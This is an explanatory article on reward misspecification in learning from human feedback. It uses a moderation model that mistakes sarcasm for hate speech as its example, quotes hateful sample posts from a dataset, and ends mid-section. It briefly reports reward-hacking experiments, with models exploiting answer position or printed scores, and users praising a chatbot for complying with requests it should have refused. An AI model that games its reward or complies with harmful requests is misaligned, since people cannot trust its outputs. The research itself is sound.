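# Reward misspecification in learning from human feedback: how a moderation model comes to treat sarcasm as hate speech

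## How a moderation model learns from feedback, and what misspecification means

Online platforms use machine-learning models to find and remove hate speech. These models learn what hate speech is from raters who label posts, users who report them, and authors who appeal against removals. This feedback can differ from what the platform's designers meant by hate speech, and a model that fits the feedback closely then removes the wrong posts. Researchers call this fault reward misspecification because the training signal (the "reward") specifies the wrong goal.

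On Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish discussion site where users write short entries under shared titles, one title is about whether the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world. A user answered, "Minibus drivers and taxi drivers rule the world." The entry mocks the question and attacks no group. Suppose a moderation model removes it as hate speech. This is a false positive, a harmless post that the model has flagged as hateful. The model could make this mistake because the entry is in a thread about Jews and claims that some group runs everything, and most posts of that sort are hateful.

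The entry is an example from *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026), a test set of 479 entries from the site. Three native speakers labelled each entry as hateful or not and, separately, as sarcastic or not, which gives four kinds of post. Some are neither, like a user's remark that trash talk beats fighting, posted under a title about Turkish and Greek soldiers swearing at each other. Some are openly hateful, like one user's demand that Afghans and Pakistanis get out of the country. Others, like the taxi-driver entry, are harmless sarcasm. The rest are sarcastic hate, which attacks a group through mock praise, irony or feigned politeness. Under a title about an "invasion" of a beach by Syrians, one user pretends to sympathise, saying the poor things are tired from the war and asking if they shouldn't enjoy the sea a little.

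Raters had to work out what the writer of a sarcastic entry meant before deciding whether it was hateful. An entry counted as hateful if that intended meaning demeaned a group, called for its exclusion, generalised about it negatively or showed hostility to it. This is a fair statement of the intended distinction, the one a platform's designers want their model to make, and it depends on meaning. Wording is only evidence of meaning, and it is bad evidence with sarcasm because a sarcastic entry can sound more or less hateful than its writer meant.

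### From feedback to a training target

The simpler way to use feedback is to fit a classifier. Raters label each post 1 if it is hateful and 0 if it is not, and training adjusts a model to bring its output $p(x)$, the estimated probability that post $x$ is hateful, as close to those labels as possible. The usual penalty is $-\log p(x)$ when the label is 1 and $-\log(1-p(x))$ when it is 0, so the penalty is large when the model confidently disagrees with the rater. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar setup at Meta, in which the model receives an instruction, the platform's content rules and the post, and returns a probability that the post breaks the rules.

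The labels act as a reward in that set-up, even though there is no explicit one, because they alone determine which outputs training strengthens. Liu and colleagues also use labels in an explicit reward. They train language models by reinforcement learning, a method in which the model tries out answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One part of the score depends on whether the final answer matches the correct label, and the other parts cover format, length and the quality of the reasoning. *BLM-Guard* (2026), a system for moderating advertisements, similarly includes a rule-based correctness check in its reward.

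Suppose the reward is one point for matching the label and zero for missing it, and let $q$ be the share of raters who would call a given post hateful. If the label comes from one rater drawn at random, flagging the post earns $q$ points on average and leaving it up earns $1-q$, so flagging scores better whenever $q$ is above one half. (A classifier fitted to the same labels, with enough data and capacity, ends up with $p(x)=q$.) If 70% of raters take the taxi-driver joke for hate speech, flagging it earns 0.7 on average and leaving it up earns 0.3. The writer's intent affects these averages only by changing how many raters would call the post hateful.

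The second way uses comparisons, and it is the usual way to train chatbots. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes it as three steps that developers repeat. They first collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, for example by showing a rater two outputs and asking which is better. They then fit a reward model, a second model that imitates those judgements by giving each output a single score. Finally, they train the policy, the model whose behaviour they care about, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its initial behaviour. In moderation, the two outputs might be responses to the same post, one that removes it and one that leaves it up, each with a reason.

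Getting from "which is better" to a score takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, also adopt. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two outputs, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function $\sigma$ of A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, raters pick A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Because only the difference matters, adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

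Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable under the formula. If 70% of raters prefer the response that removes the taxi-driver joke, the best-fitting score for removing it is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, higher than the score for leaving it up. A policy trained on these scores therefore gets more reward for removing the joke.

The two routes are more similar than they look. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order, and they propose ordinary binary classifiers as an alternative to Bradley-Terry. For a moderation model, this means that small errors in the scores are acceptable as long as the order is right. If most raters misread a joke, the order will be reversed on either route.

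### Thresholds and error rates

A platform turns a probability into an action with a decision threshold $\tau$, flagging the post if $p(x) \geq \tau$. It may use more than one threshold. According to *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025), platforms have used hate speech classifiers that send a post to a human reviewer at lower confidence and remove it automatically only at very high confidence. Choosing a threshold is a business decision as much as a technical one. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would require much higher confidence before its filters took content down.

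An invented example can help in judging any such setting. Of 10,000 posts with hostile wording, 9,500 are hateful and 500 are harmless sarcasm. A model flags 9,000 of the hateful posts and 300 of the sarcastic ones. *SarcasTraps* could not supply a realistic ratio of hateful to sarcastic posts, because Metin and Keküllüoğlu looked for titles where hate was likely.

- Recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags: 9,000 of 9,500, or 94.7%.
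- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful: 9,000 of 9,300, or 96.8%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model flags: 300 of 500, or 60%.

The first two figures look excellent, but the model removes most of the jokes. A crude rule that flags all 10,000 posts has 100% recall and 95% precision. It is right about 95% of posts, while the model, with 9,000 correct removals and 200 jokes correctly left up, is right about 92%. Overall accuracy therefore favors the crude rule, even though its false positive rate is 100%.

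The false positive rate also depends on which harmless posts are counted. All the harmless posts in the example are sarcastic, but most harmless posts on a whole platform are not, so a model could flag 60% of the harmless sarcasm and still have a very low overall rate. Raising the threshold does not necessarily help, because the model stops flagging only the posts with the lowest scores, and those are the sarcastic ones only if it already scores sarcasm below hate speech.

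### What misspecification is, and what it is not

Reward misspecification means that a training signal favours something other than the intended distinction, so a model can fit the signal perfectly and still not learn that distinction. The idea predates its use for human feedback. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* studied reinforcement learning in four environments with deliberately flawed rewards, and found that more capable agents typically collected more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In learning from human feedback, the flaw is unintentional and comes from the labels or comparisons.

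Terminology varies. Casper and colleagues sort the problems by the step where they arise (feedback, reward model, policy) and use "misspecification" only for the attempt to represent one person's values, or a whole society's, with a single reward function. They class raters' mistakes as feedback problems. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) divides the problems into model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralization. For moderation, the wider definition is more useful, because a platform that trains on a bad signal gets the same removals whether the raters were careless, divided or missing the context. But it should exclude three related problems that need different fixes.

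Random label noise is the least harmful of these. Suppose every rater has a 20% chance of mislabelling any post. A harmless post then has $q = 0.2$ and a hateful one $q = 0.8$, and the reward still favours the right decision on both. Taking the majority of five raters cuts the error to about 6%, provided that they err independently. If instead 70% of raters misread a certain kind of joke, a majority of five gets it wrong about 84% of the time, and a larger panel is wrong even more often. This is a systematic error. It recurs on the same kind of post, so averaging more feedback does not cancel it. Casper and colleagues warn that raters' mistakes can be correlated in this way.

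Disagreement between raters is therefore a poor guide to how much noise there is. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77%, and object that current methods treat the differences as noise, so that the majority wins. Pitis's later work with Xiao and others changes the picture for his own "ambiguous" category. Pitis and colleagues suppose that a preference depends on a context $c$ which the question leaves out, so that the model has to guess a context $\hat{c}$. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in value between two outputs and $\hat{\Delta}$ the reward model's estimate of it. Then

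$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \leq |\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c| + |\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}|$$

The first term is the error that remains when the model has the right context, and the second is the error caused by guessing the wrong context. Someone who mistakes the writer defending the taxi driver for a believer in secret world government may still judge such a believer correctly, in which case the error belongs to the second term. On this account, part of what Pitis had called ambiguity is missing information that a platform could in principle supply.

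A shortage of data is a different problem from misspecification. A random sample of 200 posts from the running example would contain only about ten harmless jokes for the model to learn from. Such shortages occur in practice. Liu and colleagues report that expert reviewers need a couple of months of training and then produce a few hundred labels a week. More labels help, within limits. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* points out that with enough data, a model's error on the training sample comes arbitrarily close to its expected error, but a low expected error guarantees accuracy only where the training data are dense. Adding ten thousand posts with hardly any jokes would therefore barely improve the model's accuracy on jokes. To tell a shortage from misspecification, one can collect many more harmless jokes and have the same raters label them by the same procedure. The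 model's errors on jokes will shrink if the problem was a shortage, but if the raters misread the jokes, the model will predict the wrong label with more confidence.

Reward misspecification is hardest to distinguish from goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is good but the policy generalises badly from it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a system can competently pursue the wrong goal even though its specification is correct. In the standard example, a video-game agent is rewarded for collecting a coin that always lies at the end of the level during training. The agent learns to run to the end of the level, whether or not the coin is there. A moderation model could fail in the same way if every training label were right but every post with hostile wording happened to be hateful. It could score perfectly in training by reacting to the wording,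 then wrongly flag a joke with hostile wording after deployment. Casper and colleagues note that the reward model can also generalise badly from correct labels, so the failure can occur in either the reward model or the policy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that a system can also have an imperfect goal and then generalise badly from it.

Recent experiments make this last distinction less clear. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice maths problems whose correct answer was always option A. On a test with shuffled answers, one small model chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, against 67% for the same model after training on shuffled answers. The paper describes such a reward as correct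 for each example but "underspecified at the policy level", and one could reasonably call that a fault in the reward. It still differs from misspecification as defined above, in which the wrong behaviour earns more reward, so a better learner would not fix the problem. Here, choosing A and solving the problem earned the same reward, and some larger models trained with it kept solving the problems.

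Checking the labels is necessary, but a model trained on correct labels can still learn the wrong rule. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three language models on correctly labelled questions with a score printed beside each option. The right option always had the high score. When they moved the high score to a wrong option, the models followed it on 97–100% of questions. With the scores removed, the same models still averaged 72–78% accuracy, so an ordinary test would have revealed little of the problem. Most of these experiments concern models fitted directly to labels, as a classifier is. A smaller experiment trained a single model on comparisons and also found dependence on the printed score at two of its three settings. Jia and Wu did not test reinforcement learning against a learned reward model.

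## What people's feedback records

A model can only learn what its feedback contains. Most of the people who give that feedback answer a related question rather than "is this hate speech?", and they often lack the information they would need to judge whether something is hate speech.

### The question each person answers

Paid raters' answers come closest to the intended distinction, because the platform writes the question. Metin and Keküllüoğlu asked whether an entry's intended meaning was hostile to a group, which is nearly that distinction. Other projects ask looser questions. Raters for Civil Comments, a public archive of comments on news articles, chose among "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic" (Yue, 2026, *"You" Is Not Toxic*). Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it mentions, on a scale from 1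 to 5. People also use "toxic" for plain rudeness, so a rater can answer honestly and still give a moderation model the wrong label for a rude joke.

Small changes in a question's wording can change people's answers a good deal. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked paid workers whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. They counted "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, averaged 0.33 on the first question and 0.55 on the second. A platform could get quite different training sets from the same workers and tweets, depending on which question it asked.

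A report means roughly that a user wants the platform to act on a post. The user may find the post hateful, but may also dislike its author or disagree with its politics. If the form requires a category, the user may pick whichever seems most likely to get the post removed. The number of reports also depends on the size and views of the audience. If 200,000 people see a joke and one in 10,000 reports it, the joke gets 20 reports, while a hateful post in a group of 500 people who agree with it may get none. A model trained to predict reports would rate the joke as worse than the hateful post.

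A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records that a person liked or disliked something, but often not what. Under a removal notice, they could be rating the decision, the post or the tone of the notice. Emoji are no better for telling harmless sarcasm from sarcastic hate, because both are meant to be funny. A reader who enjoys the fake sympathy for Syrians on the beach leaves the same laughing face as a reader who enjoys the line about taxi drivers. Explicit ratings are also not reliably better than guesses from behaviour. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) cites machine-translation research in which users' implicit signals were more useful than their star ratings.

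Replies in conversation contain more information, but somebody has to interpret them, and at scale that is a job for a language model. Kongsilp had one such model write 6,506 reactions of known kinds to an assistant's work, and later had the same model label them. It read about half of the sarcastic reactions as approval, and about half of the politely unhappy ones. A user who answers a removal notice with "great work, you have saved the nation from a taxi joke" might therefore count as a satisfied customer. (An author who appeals is answering yet another question, whether the platform treated them fairly.)

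### Why more raters can make it worse

The clue that a post is sarcastic is often in the comment above it or in what the author usually posts. Raters who see only the post lack that clue and judge it by its wording, which is hostile in the posts at issue here. Their errors are therefore systematic, because they tend to make the same mistake of labeling sarcasm as hate speech.

Measuring how often outsiders miss sarcasm requires knowing what the writer meant. Oprea and Magdy (*iSarcasm*, 2019) asked Twitter users to submit their own sarcastic and non-sarcastic tweets and to explain the sarcastic ones. Three outside raters then judged each tweet in a test set. At least two of the three missed the sarcasm in 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets (30%) and took 50 of the 372 sincere ones for sarcasm. Oprea and Magdy also re-examined an older dataset, in which raters had judged tweets after hashtags such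 as #sarcasm were removed. Those raters had called 58% of the originally tagged tweets not sarcastic. That figure probably overstates the error rate, since some people use the tag to talk about sarcasm.

Neither number is the one a moderation platform needs. A rater who misses the sarcasm in a tweet about an empty fridge does not go on to call it hate speech. So take the rate as an assumption, and suppose that each rater mistakes a harmless sarcastic post for hate with probability $e = 0.6$, independently of the others. With $n$ raters per post, $n$ odd, the majority label is wrong with probability

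$$P_n(e) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, e^k (1-e)^{n-k}$$

For three raters this is $3(0.6)^2(0.4) + (0.6)^3 = 0.648$. In the earlier example, 500 of the 10,000 posts were harmless jokes. Using one label per post mislabels about 300 of them, a majority vote of three raters mislabels about 324, and a majority vote of nine mislabels about 367.

The condition is $e > 1/2$. Above one half, the majority's error rate climbs towards 100% as the platform adds raters. Below one half it falls towards zero, and at exactly one half it does not move. (If raters' mistakes on a given post are correlated, extra raters change less in either direction.)

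The platform might not notice, because the same extra raters improve the labels on everything else. Suppose raters miss an openly hateful post only 10% of the time, and apply that to the other 9,500 posts:

| Raters per post | Jokes labelled hateful (of 500) | Hateful posts labelled harmless (of 9,500) | Correct labels overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 950 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 324 | 266 | 94.1% |
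| 9 | 367 | 8 | 96.2% |

Anyone who judged the larger panel by the last column would call it money well spent.

Adding raters reduces errors only on the kinds of post that raters misread less than half the time, so an average below one half, such as the 30% in the iSarcasm test, doesn't guarantee that a majority vote will label every kind correctly. Suppose 350 of 500 jokes are obvious, with a misreading rate of 0.2, and 150 are deadpan, with a rate of 0.8. The average is 0.38. One rater per post mislabels about 190 jokes, three mislabel 171 and nine mislabel 154. The panel helps overall, but the total can't fall below 150, because a large enough panel gets every deadpan joke wrong, with about 80% of its raters agreeing on the wrong label.

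### What changes a rater's label

If missing context causes the misreadings, showing raters the thread could reduce them. Experiments have found that context changes labels, but not always in the same direction. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes two of them. In one, raters labelled 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages with and without the page title and the previous comment. About 5% of the labels changed, mostly from harmless to toxic. In the other, raters labelled 8,000 tweets, and the share they called abusive fell from 18% without the preceding messages to 10% with them. Context could therefore help a platform that mistakes sarcasm for abuse, but it can also reveal that a polite sentence is an insult.

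The Civil Comments raters saw each comment alone. They labelled replies to toxic comments as toxic 2.48 times as often as replies to other comments. Yue found that this ratio rose to 3.36 when other raters relabelled 9,903 of the replies with the parent comment in view. Suvarna and colleagues found that added context moved labels towards "toxic" for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and towards "not toxic" for posts about the other five groups in the study. Their evidence is weaker on this point than on others because a language model wrote both the posts and the surrounding conversation.

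Raters' judgements also depend on what they are told about the author. In the 2019 experiment, Sap, Card and colleagues collected five judgements on each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw a note on its likely dialect, and a third was prompted to think about the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers to "could this offend anyone?" was 42.5% without the note and 33.1% with it. The prompt about race had a similar effect and also made workers less likely to take offence themselves. The researchers note that some workers may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. Even so, a platform's choice to hide the author from its raters affects the labels.

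Ratings also vary with the rater's beliefs. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts and fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). Those who thought hate speech does serious harm found the same posts more racist (0.53). A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, was closer to ordinary labelling work and found the same pattern, though less strongly. More conservative raters were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic. One of the 15 posts is a joke about AIDS in Africa that ends with the writer saying they are white. The researchers had to decide what the joke meant before they could class it as anti-Black.

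Replacing the raters with language models does not remove the problem and can add a new one. Yue compared models' labels with those of human raters on 1.25 million news comments and found that the models treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments that most human raters called non-toxic, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those with four or more uses of it. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku labeled a recommendation to read an "awesome article" toxic when it was addressed to "you", but not when it used "they" instead.

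All seven models in the study had this bias, so averaging their labels would not remove it. Deeper replies contain more "you", so discussions seemed to grow more toxic with each level of replies according to Haiku's labels, but not according to the human labels. The distortion was larger when Haiku could see the parent comment. Sarcastic replies often address the person they mock, so the bias probably affects them too, but Yue did not test sarcasm separately.

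### Replies as a training signal

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated 109 chatbot conversations and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback on the previous answer, most of it negative. To test whether complaints could improve a model, they had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that users had complained about, once from the original request alone and once with the complaint included. They then fine-tuned two small models on each set of rewrites.

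With the model Vicuna-7B and conversations from the WildChat collection, training on the complaint-aware rewrites raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, from 6.38 to 6.86, but lowered it on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, from 27.97 to 23.38. Across both models and two collections of conversations, the complaints helped in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench, once by almost 20 points. The study suggests that a model trained to guess users' unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

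Praise was also a poor guide. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and inspection showed that users were praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. The moderation equivalent would be learning from the thanks of people whose sarcastic hate speech the model had left up. Liu, Zhang and Choi also tried training Vicuna towards praised answers and away from criticised ones, using only the direction of the feedback, which is about what a thumbs button provides. This left Vicuna's MT-Bench score almost unchanged and lowered its WildBench score.

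In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) think this pessimism comes from bad measurement. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, a large model fixed the problem 70% of the time without the complaint and 89% with it, while a small model's rate rose from 26% to 53%. For cases in which only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, they asked a strong language model which revision was better. It chose the right one in just 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. If automatic judges overlook such corrections, tests that use language models as judges, including both benchmarks above, will understate the value of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that the complaints contain information the models lack and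 could not produce by judging themselves.

The gain is real but smaller than it looks. A revision counted as successful if it dealt with the complaint, but the model saw the complaint for only one of the two revisions. Human judgments agreed with this measure well on artificial errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on real conversations (0.24). In the artificial tests, telling the large model how to fix its error raised its success rate by about 9 percentage points, while telling it only that something was wrong raised it by 3.4. For the small model, the gains were about 32 and 10 points. Most of the value therefore comes from the complaint's content. The study did not train any model, so it leaves open whether the benefit would survive training.

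Both findings can be true. Before their test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded complaints that expressed one person's taste, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should have been vegan. Just under half of the complaints remained. Liu, Zhang and Choi used complaints of every sort, so their models may have learned to apply one user's taste to everyone. A moderation platform would similarly have to separate complaints that the model misread a post from complaints that the user didn't like the post.

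Sorting feedback cannot help if the user doesn't know the answer. Kongsilp trained a small model every night on the day's attempts that a second model judged successful from users' reactions. In a simulated shop, three of five runs collapsed after the first night because the second model had classified between one and three polite give-ups ("thank you so much for trying") as success. A later version interpreted reactions more carefully, and did so correctly in a simulated customer-service task. But the customers could not see whether their request had gone through, and 80% of the attempts selected for training were failures that customers had responded to with thanks. The users were simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real ones. But the same problem is common in moderation, where most users never see a removed post and can't say whether it was a joke.

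### When readers disagree without being wrong

The raters discussed so far were mistaken about something, usually what the writer meant. Raters can also disagree without such a mistake, as when two people agree that a post is a joke and agree about its target, but differ on whether it is hateful. These two kinds of disagreement are hard to separate in practice. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) distinguishes careless labels from ambiguous posts and counts sarcasm as a source of ambiguity, but for a given joke the ambiguity could be about its meaning or about where hate speech begins.

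Disagreement of this kind is common even among people applying the same rules. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) report two studies in which moderators reviewed comments from large Reddit communities. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% of the comments in one study and 23% in the other. Suvarna and colleagues recruited 828 American raters and gave each post to three members of the group it mentioned and three outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often, especially posts about women, Jewish people, LGBTQ+ people and Black people, but on posts about Asians they more often missed harm that members saw. If a platform's raters are mostly outsiders, their tendency to call more posts toxic will alone produce some false positives.

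Averaging the labels hides how raters disagree. If 60% of raters' choices favour removing a post, the reward model gives removal the same score whether two groups are each certain and opposed or every rater is unsure and picks removal six times in ten. In the first case, the score favours one group's judgement over the other's without showing that the groups disagree.

With more than two options, a reward model can even score one option above another that most raters prefer. Suppose raters compare three responses to a post: removing it, showing it behind a warning and leaving it up. Sixty per cent find the post hateful and rank the responses in that order. The other 40% see an edgy joke and rank the warning first, leaving it up second and removal last. If raters compare each pair equally often, the warning wins 70% of its comparisons, removal 60% and leaving it up 20%. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry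 scores follow the same order, because at the best fit each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The reward model therefore gives the warning the highest score, although 60% of raters would rather remove the post. Without the option of leaving the post up, which no rater ranks first, removal would score highest.

Ranking options by their average share of wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference learning follows this rule when the model's input omits something that affects people's judgements, which they call hidden context. Here the hidden context is the rater's group. It could equally be whether the rater had seen the thread, in which case the groups are people who got the joke and people who didn't.

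Several methods keep the disagreement in the data. The simplest is to decide whose answer counts. Suvarna and colleagues trained classifiers on group members' labels, treating those labels as correct, and the classifiers matched members' judgements better than general-purpose models did. Koshy and colleagues describe a more flexible approach called jury learning, in which a model predicts how each rater would label a post and whoever runs the system chooses which raters to count. This requires knowing which rater gave which label, but not having several labels per post. Another approach predicts only how much raters will disagree, which requires several labels per post but no record of who gave them.

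Venire, the system Koshy and colleagues built, predicts each moderator's decision and sends a post to a panel when those decisions are likely to differ. On a large public set of toxicity labels, sending a third of the cases to a panel made decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller set based on a real Reddit rule, this took 60% of cases. Consistent decisions can still be wrong, and if most of a panel would misread a joke, the panel will remove it more reliably than one moderator would. Individual labels record disagreement that a majority vote discards. In the running example, four raters in ten understood the joke, so a platform that kept their labels could at least see that the post was in dispute. But if 95% of raters misread a deadpan joke, the platform would get no such warning, because the raters would appear to agree.

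## What the reward model learns from the labels

The model receives each rater's label as a one for hateful or a zero for harmless, without the rater's reasons. It computes a score for each post and converts that score into a probability $p$ that the post is hateful. Training then adjusts the score by a small amount proportional to $y-p$, where $y$ is the label, so the score rises if the post was labelled hateful and falls if it was labelled harmless. Each adjustment also changes the scores of other posts with the same features, so posts that the model cannot tell apart get the same score.

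The simplest case is a model with one feature, whether the wording is hostile. All 10,000 posts in the running example have hostile wording, so they share a single $p$. If the labels are correct, 9,500 posts push it up by $1-p$ each and 500 push it down by $p$ each. The pushes balance when

$$9{,}500\,(1-p) = 500\,p, \qquad \text{so } p = 0.95$$

which is the share of hateful posts. A fitted classifier matches the share of "hateful" labels for any group of posts with a common score, just as it does for a single post with many raters. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, uses the standard name for losses with this property, "strictly proper". They give accurate probabilities, but accurate only for the group as a whole.

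### Two ways to flag every joke

The one-feature model gives every post a score of 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags all 10,000 posts and is correct on 95% of them, but it removes all 500 jokes even though every label was correct. More posts of the same kind would only make the 0.95 estimate more precise. Moving the threshold doesn't help either, because at 0.94 the model still removes every joke and at 0.96 it leaves up all the hate speech. This is a capacity failure, since the model can't represent the difference between a joke and an attack.

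Suppose the model now has a feature that identifies harmless sarcasm without error, but is trained on the flawed labels from the previous section, where single raters called 300 of the 500 jokes hateful. To keep the two faults separate, suppose also that all the hateful posts are labeled correctly. The model learns to score hateful posts 1 and jokes 0.6, so at a threshold of 0.5 it again flags all 500 jokes, including the 200 that the raters labeled correctly. This label failure raises the error rate on jokes from 60% for the raters to 100% for the model.

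| | Correct labels | 300 of 500 jokes labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Model cannot represent sarcasm | 0.95 for every post; flags all 500 jokes | 0.98 for every post; flags all 500 jokes |
| Model recognises sarcasm | 0 for jokes; flags none | 0.6 for jokes; flags all 500 jokes |

A platform with faults in both its labels and its model has to repair both. If it improves only one, it will remove as many jokes as before and may conclude that the repair was worthless.

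To find out which fault is present, a platform could compare the model's scores for hateful posts with its scores for a few dozen jokes whose writers have confirmed what they meant. If the two sets of scores look alike, the model is not telling the posts apart. If the jokes score lower but still above the threshold, the labels are the more likely cause. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would then correct every error, increasing accuracy from 95% to 100% when measured against what the writers meant. But the platform measures accuracy against the flawed labels, and by that measure the change would lower accuracy from 98% to 97%, which would give the platform a reason not to make it.

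Some designers would instead make mistakes on harmless posts count for more in training. With weight $w_1$ on hateful posts and $w_0$ on harmless ones, Gans shows that the best output for a group with hateful share $q$ becomes

$$\frac{w_1 q}{w_1 q + w_0(1-q)}$$

If harmless posts count double, the score for jokes in the label failure falls from 0.6 to 0.43 and the jokes stay up. In the capacity failure, doubling only lowers the shared score from 0.95 to 0.90. Once harmless posts count more than 19 times as much, that score drops below 0.5 and the model stops flagging anything. Weighting is therefore equivalent to changing the threshold, at least for a model that fits its data freely. Gans argues that weighting can be worse in practice, because training usually includes penalties on complexity. Combined with those penalties, the weights can make a model stop learning distinctions that no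 later threshold can recover. The paper recommends training for accurate probabilities first, then setting the threshold according to how harmful each kind of mistake is, except when the people using the scores find them too much work to apply well.

Strictly speaking, only the label failure is reward misspecification, because in the capacity failure the labels are correct for every post. The distinction matters less once the model's score is used as the reward to train a policy, because the reward is wrong in either case.

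### When the deciding information is not in the input

Both repairs assume that the answer is somewhere in what the model receives. It may not be. The fake sympathy for the Syrians on the beach was plainly mockery because of the thread's title. Under a title about rescue dogs back from a war zone, the same words would be kind. A model that receives only the words has to give both posts the same score. If $c$ stands for the thread, the speaker and the audience, the best it can do is average over them:

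$$p(x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\; P(\text{hateful} \mid x, c)$$

If 70 of every 100 posts with the same wording are hateful, each gets a score of 0.7, and the model removes the 30 kind posts too. Gans describes chatbots in the same way. Whether an answer is acceptable depends on the user's unstated intention, so the score averages over the possible intentions.

A larger model cannot help, because the two inputs are identical. Better raters cannot help either, because the model would still learn 0.7 even if they read the whole thread and labeled all 100 posts correctly. Giving the thread to the model but not to the raters would also fail, because the model would learn to reproduce the raters' misreadings. Missing input can be mistaken for a lack of model capacity, since jokes and attacks get similar scores in both cases. One way to distinguish the two causes is to show people who know the site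 exactly what the model receives. If they can't separate the jokes from the attacks, a better model probably won't either.

### Several rewards can fit the same feedback

Suppose that the input is complete, the labels are correct and the model is capable. The feedback may still leave open which reward function the model learns. A reward function is identifiable if the feedback rules out all the others. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, comparisons depend only on differences between scores, so two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ fit equally well whenever

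$$r_1(x,A) - r_1(x,B) = r_2(x,A) - r_2(x,B)$$

for every pair that the raters compared. This freedom does harm when two functions agree on everything the raters saw and disagree on something they didn't.

A moderation model could learn a crude rule that flags every post with hostile wording, or a finer rule that makes an exception when the accusation is absurd, such as the claim that taxi drivers rule the world. Both rules fit perfectly if the training data contains no absurd accusations. If five such jokes, labeled as not hateful, are added to 10,000 posts, the finer rule fits better, but only slightly. Assuming the crude rule gives each joke a 0.99 chance of being hateful and the finer rule gives it 0.01, the finer rule's average penalty is only 0.0023 lower and its accuracy only 0.05 percentage points higher. If three of the five jokes were mislabeled as hateful, the crude rule would fit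 better. A test set from the same source would contain about as few of these jokes, so it would barely distinguish the two rules.

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) trained language models to choose between two invented hotels. The better hotel depended on price, distance and rating, but irrelevant details, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, were correlated with quality in the training data. On test data of the same kind, one model chose correctly 92.25% of the time and another 92.40%. When the researchers reversed that correlation, the first model fell to 64.20% and the second only to 86.70%. This isn't a strict case of non-identifiability, because the second model had trained on some extra comparisons, but it shows that an ordinary test can reveal little about the rule behind a score.

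### A true part and a spurious part

Gans writes a flawed reward as a mixture:

$$r(x,z) = \alpha\, q(x,z) + (1-\alpha)\, s(x,z)$$

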